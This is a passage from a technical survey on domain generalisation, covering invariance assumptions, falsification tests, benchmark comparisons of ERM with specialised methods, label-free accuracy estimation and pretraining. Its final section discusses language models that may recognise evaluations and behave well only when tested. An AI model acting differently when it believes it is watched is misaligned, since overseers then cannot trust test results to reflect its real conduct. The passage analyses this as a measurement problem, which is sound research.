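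Recorded environments are most useful if they differ in the ways that matter. To check this, Zhou and colleagues propose calculating each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and taking the gap between the highest and lowest values. The median of these gaps is a practical substitute for their parameter γ. For neural networks, they apply the same method to the learned features.

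On Colored MNIST, the median gap was 0.12 in the less diverse setting and 0.45 in the more diverse one, and IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% to 84%. The gap was also larger in the more diverse setting on CelebA and Waterbirds. But on those two datasets the team created the more diverse setting by removing a bias that all environments shared, which makes the problem easier for any method. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training also rose, from 76% to 89%.

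A reading above zero doesn't prove that the environments differ, because the highest of several noisy correlations normally exceeds the lowest even if the true values are equal. In the less diverse version of Colored MNIST, colour had the same relation to the label in every training environment, and the reading was still 0.12. The reading can also be high even though some combination of features, like the sum of dose and nurse visits, has a relation to the label that never changes. The diagnostic is more useful as a warning. If the reading is low, Zhou and colleagues recommend collecting data from more varied environments instead of more data from similar ones.

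### Tests of several assumptions at once

Some assumptions can be tested only in combination. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, use such a combination to look for hidden factors that affect both a treatment and its outcome. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to patients who are sicker than the records show, the drug will look less effective than it is. Data from one hospital generally can't reveal such a factor.

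With several hospitals, they add the assumption that prescribing habits and patients' responses vary independently from one hospital to another. The test has three steps:

1. At each hospital, fit one model that predicts who receives the drug and another that predicts the outcome.
2. Measure how strongly the coefficients of the two models vary together across hospitals.
3. Compare the result with what arises by chance when the prescribing coefficients are shuffled between hospitals.

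The two sets of coefficients should be unrelated if there is no hidden factor, habits and responses vary independently, and both models have the right form. A hidden factor can make the coefficients vary together because it influences both sets.

A rejection shows that at least one of these conditions is false, but it doesn't show which one. There might be a hidden factor, or the models might have the wrong form. Hospitals where the drug works better might also prescribe it more often, which violates independence even without a hidden factor. In one simulation with no hidden factor, Karlsson and Krijthe fitted straight-line models to data with curved relations, and the false-alarm rate rose above the intended 5%.

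They also advise users to treat the assumptions as true if the test does not reject them, which is too generous. The test is unlikely to find a hidden factor if there are few hospitals. Even with many, their theorem guarantees detection only if prescribing habits or the distribution of the hidden factor varies between hospitals.

*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) uses a similar idea to distinguish hidden factors from selective recording of patients. If a hidden factor changes, the variables it affects all appear to change together. If the rule for selecting patients changes, the variables that influence selection and the causes of those variables appear to change. Both conclusions require the true changes to be rare and independent. A hospital that replaced its scanners and revised its admission policy in the same year would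 violate this assumption, and if many hospitals did so, the coincidence could look like a hidden bias.

The same ambiguity affects tests with only two assumptions. In *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026) combine a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones and multiply evidence over successive batches, much as Choi's method does over patients. They point out that the data alone can only show that the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from a reference distribution. Attributing the difference to the label frequencies requires assuming that $P(X\mid Y)$ is fixed, while attributing it to $P(Y\mid X)$ requires assuming that $P(X)$ is fixed.

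One of Tenzer and colleagues' applications is the evaluation of language models, where $Y$ is a person's verdict on an answer and $X$ is a cheaper verdict from another language model. Suppose the automatic judge rates a new model's answers more favourably than the old model's. The new model is better if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models' answers, but if it merely writes in a style that the judge overrates, its answers may be no better. Tenzer and colleagues prove that their false-alarm limit holds however inaccurate the predictions are, but they assume that one of the two distributions is fixed.

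Running several tests that depend on different assumptions can help. Karlsson and Krijthe compared their test with an older one that assumes patients with the same recorded characteristics respond equally at all hospitals. When responses differed between hospitals, the older test raised false alarms and theirs did not. So if only the older test rejects, it is plausible that responses differ between hospitals, but the newer test may instead lack power.

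### Conditions on environments that nobody recorded

Methods that infer environments from pooled data rely on their own assumptions, which cannot be checked from that data. For example, if a test wrongly labels $X_2$ spurious in 5% of pooled samples from World B, it will also label $X_2$ spurious in only 5% of pooled samples from World A, where $X_2$ is spurious.

ZIN's conditions on its auxiliary variable refer to the invariant and spurious features, so checking the conditions requires already knowing which features are which. Chen and colleagues' assumptions for graphs have the same problem, and they also refer to unrecorded environments.

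A small set of examples with recorded environments would help a lot. In World A, $X_2$ agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. About 200 examples from each environment are enough to detect that difference at the 5% significance level with 80% probability. Finding out where 400 old images came from may therefore be more useful than collecting millions of new images of unknown origin.

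### How wrong can an assumption be?

Karlsson and Krijthe distinguish falsification, or looking for evidence that an assumption is false, from sensitivity analysis, or working out what would follow if it were. Sensitivity analysis is always possible, but falsification requires an assumption with testable consequences.

In the medical example, label shift fixes the test's positive rates at 90% for the ill and 30% for the healthy. Suppose instead that each rate could differ by up to 5 percentage points in the target. If 78% of tests in the target are positive, exact label shift implies that 80% of patients are ill. That share falls to 72% if the two rates are 95% and 35%, and rises to 88% if they are 85% and 25%, so the answer is now a range, as in partial identification. The 5-point limit is also an assumption, but a doctor may find it easier to defend than the claim that the rates haven't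 changed.

We can also ask how wrong the assumption would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the hospital will open a new ward if more than half of these patients are ill. If the true positive rate stays at 90%, the false positive rate would have to rise from 30% to 66% before the estimated share of ill patients fell to half. Someone who knows the test can judge whether such a rise is credible. If they think it isn't, the decision to open the ward doesn't depend on label shift holding exactly.

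### Can domain knowledge replace a test?

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes causal knowledge as knowledge of the mechanisms that stay the same when circumstances change. Someone who has it can keep the other relations and relearn only the one that changed.

Such knowledge usually also comes from data, but not from the data the model's builders have. A laboratory may have tried the medical test on samples of known disease status from many countries and found the same rate of positives among diseased samples everywhere, and likewise among healthy ones. That would be good evidence for label shift at a new hospital, even though the source data and unlabelled target inputs could never confirm it. An assumption that can't be tested with the data at hand may still be well supported by other evidence.

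The assumption that a mechanism stays the same is better supported for some mechanisms than for others. Physics gives good reason to think that fluid in the lungs absorbs X-rays the same way at every hospital. But the data also depend on when doctors order X-rays, when they insert chest drains and what they record as pneumonia, and there is much less reason to expect these habits to be the same. An expert on lungs might have assumed label shift between the three hospital systems in the pneumonia study without noticing that the systems used different procedures to produce their labels.

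Experts can also agree on a causal graph and still choose different features. According to *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), one team of medical researchers selected the outcome's Markov blanket, the set of variables that makes all others redundant for predicting it. Another team selected only the outcome's causes. In the example with bacteria and drug dose, the dose depends on how ill the patient is, so it is in the Markov blanket but is not one of the causes. The better choice depends on whether dosing habits will change, which an ordinary causal graph does not show.

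*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) notes that people typically lack full causal knowledge and can only name several sets of features that might be invariant. It studies when adding such a list to limited source and target data improves predictions.

Knowledge of this kind is more convincing if the experts commit to it before they see the target data. For example, they might state that label shift holds and that about 80% of the new hospital's patients are ill. Together, these claims predict that 78% of patients will test positive, so unlabelled results could refute them if, say, only 50% did. The first few dozen diagnoses would also help check the claims. If the hospital has not yet supplied any data, neither check is possible, and the case for label shift depends entirely on what people know about the test and the patients.

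## Do these limits show in practice, and do large pretrained models escape them?

Models often do work in new environments, which is an obvious objection to the theory. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, an ordinary network trained on three of the styles correctly classifies about 86% of the pictures in the fourth, on average. The two-worlds argument allows this result, but wouldn't by itself have led anyone to expect it. Methods designed to find invariant features also rarely do much better than ERM, which ignores environments.

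### The 2020 comparison

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them on different data and tuned them in different ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, and compared eight of these methods with ERM on seven image datasets. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random settings for each method. Including repetitions, they trained 45,900 networks.

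When they chose the settings by accuracy on held-out source images, ERM averaged 67.0% on the hidden environments and IRM averaged 66.0%. The best method, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, averaged 67.2%. They also tried two other ways of choosing the settings, and no method beat ERM's average by more than one point with any of the three.

The averages hide an exception on Colored MNIST. All nine methods scored about 52% there when the team chose settings by source accuracy. When the team used labels from the hidden environment to choose among the 20 settings, IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM to 58.5%. IRM could learn a better rule, but source accuracy gave no reason to prefer the settings that produced it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat the choice of settings as part of the learning problem, with its own assumption about how the target relates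 to the sources.

### Comparisons since then

Later work made ERM even harder to beat. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) tuned parts of ordinary training that DomainBed had left alone. They trained for longer, started from better pretrained weights, and averaged the network's weights over the course of training. This raised ERM's average on five of the DomainBed datasets from 64.2% to 68.9%, compared with 68.1% for the best combination of specialised methods in their comparison.

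The gain is smaller without pretraining. *ERM++* is designed largely to preserve what a network learned in pretraining. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives on networks that started from random weights, so there was no pretraining to preserve. ERM++ was the strongest alternative to ERM, but its largest average gain was 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. No other objective was significantly better than ERM overall either, and several were significantly worse in one of the two settings tested.

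*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The researchers trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. The table shows the average accuracy in hidden environments for four of their tasks, alongside the accuracy of a model trained on the target itself.

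| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Some of these results seem better than "marginal". One method, MOOSA, adds training puzzles such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. Its average accuracy was 1 to 8 points higher than ERM's in all ten of the main comparisons with several source environments. Other methods were less consistent. The best one on kitchen videos came last on motors, behind ERM.

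The gap to the last column is often much larger than the differences between methods. For one of the motor's operating conditions, all nine methods scored between 42% and 51%, while a model trained on that condition scored 99.8%. The recordings therefore contain enough information to diagnose the faults, but none of the methods learned how to use it from the other three conditions. A better method might have found the right rule, so this doesn't prove that the rule was unidentifiable. In October 2026, Dwork and colleagues still described carefully tuned ERM as highly competitive on standard benchmarks.

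### Why specialised methods gain so little

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conditions that a model must meet from conditions that would guarantee success. A rule that is best in every environment must be best in the training environments, and its features must keep all the information in the inputs about the label's causes. A guarantee requires more, such as training environments that together include every combination of causes and spurious features, and nobody can verify that condition with a handful of environments.

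Vuong and colleagues argue that many methods break a necessary condition while aiming for a guarantee. Zhao and colleagues showed that aligning features between environments can raise the error when label frequencies differ. Compressing the features can discard some that the target needs. When Vuong's team made such compression 100 times stronger on PACS, accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Source photographs and paintings contain many clues that sketches lack, and a model with compressed features may keep those.

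Their own method aligns features only among examples with similar predictions. It averaged 64.6%, compared with 63.3% for ERM, though it was not ahead on every dataset. Averaging weights during training helped more, raising ERM to 66.9%. They suggest that averaging preserves more of the useful information, but they give only an informal argument for this. Their theory also assumes that the training environments cover every possible value of the label's causes.

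Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that large differences between training environments bring ERM closer to invariant prediction. Wang and colleagues had attributed poor results to having too few training environments, which doesn't explain why ERM sometimes does well with only a few. In Zheng and Teng's Colored MNIST experiment, colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in the first training environment. When they lowered the agreement in the second from 80% to 50%, ERM's accuracy in the reversed-colour test rose from 28.3% to 49.5%.

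The change also reduced colour's average agreement with the label from 85% to 70%, below shape's 75%. This drop, rather than the size of the difference, may explain the result. ERM uses only the pooled data, so a single environment with 70% agreement would have had the same effect.

The example of bacteria and drug dose separates the two explanations. In it, $\mu$ measures how strongly the dose depends on illness, and the target hospital has $\mu=-1$. Suppose that ERM learns from two equally large hospitals with unlimited data:

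| μ at the two training hospitals | Difference | ERM's rule | Error at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.50 X₁ + 0.50 X₂ | 3.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.43 X₁ + 0.29 X₂ | 2.5 |
| 1 and −1 | 2 | X₁ | 1 |

The hospitals in the last two rows differ by the same amount, but the opposite dosing habits cancel out only in the last row, which leads ERM to the invariant rule there. That row's training data also include a hospital like the target. More variation can help, but its direction matters as well as its size. Zheng and Teng tested only synthetic data, and they acknowledge that the degree of shift is usually unknown in practice.

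### Estimating accuracy without labels

Researchers have made more visible progress in estimating how well a model will do on unlabelled target data. Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) in 2022. Suppose a model is right about 90% of held-out source films. ATC finds the confidence level that 10% of those films fall below. If 25% of the target films fall below it, ATC estimates 75% accuracy on the target films.

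Across many datasets, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its average error was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the best alternative. ATC did worse when the target contained subgroups absent from training, and its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four such datasets.

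Garg and colleagues explain ATC's success with a simple model that has one invariant and one spurious feature. A numerical version shows how ATC works and how it fails. Suppose a classifier adds two signals from a film, and its confidence depends on the size of the total. The lung signal always points to the right diagnosis, and its strength is spread evenly between 1 and 9. The drain signal always has strength 3 and points to the right diagnosis for 80% of source patients.

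1. When the signals agree, the classifier is right, and the total is at least 4.
2. When they conflict, it is wrong if the lung signal is below 3, which happens in a quarter of these cases. The source error is therefore 0.2 × 25% = 5%.
3. ATC sets its threshold at 1, because 5% of source patients have a total smaller than that. These are the patients with conflicting signals and a lung signal between 2 and 4.

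If the drain signal is right for only 10% of patients at a new hospital, the error rises to 0.9 × 25% = 22.5%. The share of totals below 1 also rises to 22.5%, so ATC's estimate is exactly right.

Suppose the new hospital also sees subtler cases, with lung signals between 1 and 3. The classifier is then wrong whenever the signals conflict, so its error is 90%. But only half of the conflicting cases have a total smaller than 1, so ATC estimates an error of 45%.

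Reweighting the source examples would identify the right answer here, because the correct diagnosis for any given film is the same at both hospitals and the source includes every kind of film found in the target. ATC fails because, beyond these conditions, it relies on an assumption about how confidence relates to error. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that ATC requires covariate shift, but this example shows that covariate shift isn't enough.

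A better estimator could avoid this mistake, but Garg and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that no estimator can be right under every kind of shift. Newer methods add other assumptions. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 measures that need no target labels. ATC did well on some datasets but less well on others, depending on the type of network. The measures that generally did best combined confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the possible labels. If the classes are about equally common, a model that puts nearly every image in the same class has probably failed. But if a model labels 98% of chest films healthy, it may have failed, or 98% of the patients may be healthy. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such measures can work poorly when the classes are very unequal in size.

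In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present MOVAL, a tool that adjusts a model's confidence separately for each class. Models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single adjustment doesn't suit both. MOVAL reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods in real-world classification tasks. However, the adjustments are fitted to labelled source data, and the paper mainly considers acquisition shifts, such as a change of scanner. If a new hospital defined the disease differently, its films and the model's outputs could stay exactly the same. MOVAL's estimate would then stay the same too, even if the model's accuracy had changed.

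### How success fits the impossibility results

By the two-worlds argument, every learner fails in some world. A benchmark contains only a few worlds, and its designers tend to choose similar ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the true relation between image and label. For example, a sketch of a dog counts as a dog for the same reason a photograph does. A method that relies on this relation staying the same can do well on all of those datasets without being able to detect a target where it changes.

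ERM also relies on assumptions about what stays fixed. DomainBed randomly crops the training images, changes their colours and turns some grey, except in the digit datasets. This teaches a network that colour and exact framing matter little, which is a good assumption for recognising animals in cartoons but, as Vuong and colleagues note, would be a bad one for traffic lights. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such changes as a way of removing features, which helps if the removed features are spurious.

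The choice of datasets can also favour a method. A preference for shape over colour helps on Colored MNIST and hurts on MCOLOR, but few comparisons include both. Success on one kind of shift may not carry over to another. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's 2026 method solved the reversed-colour test but did slightly worse than ERM on PACS.

Benchmark results are still useful evidence. If a method works on ten shifts between hospitals, we can reasonably expect it to work on an eleventh of the same kind. But the benchmark can't show that the next shift will be of that kind.

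### What pretraining adds

Most of these networks were pretrained on a large general dataset before they were trained on the source environments. Pretraining can supply features that make a good rule easier to learn from limited data. It can also include examples from the target environment, or from similar ones, so that the target is no longer unseen.

The second effect changes what is identifiable. Suppose the training hospitals never X-ray children, but the pretraining data include children's films with radiologists' descriptions. The data can now determine whether a certain shadow in a child is pneumonia or normal anatomy, provided that the descriptions are accurate and also apply at the new hospital. The two-worlds argument still holds, but only for pairs of worlds that produce the same pretraining data as well as the same source data. Anyone relying on pretraining is therefore assuming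 that the pretraining data cover the relevant cases missing from the source data.

Pretraining on broad data has clearly improved results. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of models that label every pixel of an image, credits large pretrained models with significant progress. Such models can also make environment records less useful. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) found that giving classifiers a short description of each picture's style, such as "a pencil sketch", helped on PACS with most pretrained networks, but helped little or not at all with the largest ones.

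In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked whether domain generalisation methods learn anything beyond what a model has already learned in pretraining. They started with a version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and had been pretrained on about 400 million such pairs from the web. Before training it further, they measured how closely it matched each test image with a caption naming the correct label, and called this measure alignment. They removed images with very low scores, which were often mislabelled, and those with very high scores, which often contained the label as text. They then divided the remaining images into two groups by alignment.

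| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | Poorly aligned wildlife images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 4.5% |
| ERM on the source environments | 71.1% | 47.0% | 16.5% |
| CLIPood, the best single method on average | 84.7% | 57.1% | 19.9% |
| Training that includes labelled target images | 91.0% | 75.8% | 83.2% |

The first two columns are averages over five datasets. CLIPood scores about 6 points below a model trained with target labels on well-aligned images, and nearly 19 points below it on poorly aligned ones. Ordinary training on the sources made the pretrained model worse on well-aligned images, probably because it overwrote useful features. CLIPood avoids much of this by keeping the model close to its pretrained state.

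Poorly aligned images are harder in general, since even the model trained with target labels does 15 points worse on them. Part of the difference between the groups therefore has nothing to do with unseen environments. The alignment score also uses the correct label, so it partly measures whether the pretrained model was already right, and a hospital can't use it to predict which of its unlabelled films the model will misread.

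The wildlife images provide stronger evidence. Automatic cameras took them at different locations, and the task is to name the animal. With labelled images from the new location, the model identifies 83.2% of the poorly aligned images, so most of them are not too hard to recognise. Without those labels, CLIPood identifies no more than 20% of them, even with pretraining and training on images from the other locations. The missing information is about the new location, although a better method might extract more of it from the other locations.

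Having similar images in the pretraining data does not guarantee accuracy either. Teterwak and colleagues found the most similar pretraining image for each test image, and the similarity between the two predicted accuracy much less well than alignment did. A model may have been trained on many images like the target's without learning their correct labels. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a test environment was absent from the pretraining data of the most widely used models, because developers rarely publish that data in full.

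### Evidence from language models

Large language models learn from much broader data than image classifiers do, but developers still train and test their behaviour in a limited set of situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) studied this in older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training on the principles behind good behaviour carried over to more situations. In the terms used for classifiers, training on cases like the test's may have taught a rule that holds only in similar environments.

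A test can also be a different environment from real use if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's testing, found more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could have the same test results as one that always behaves well.

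These findings illustrate the problem, but they don't prove that behaviour in real use is unidentifiable. The audits revealed a difference that the original test had missed. More realistic tests, records of actual use or studies of a model's internal workings might distinguish the two models above, but tests that both models detect as tests cannot, however many the developers run.
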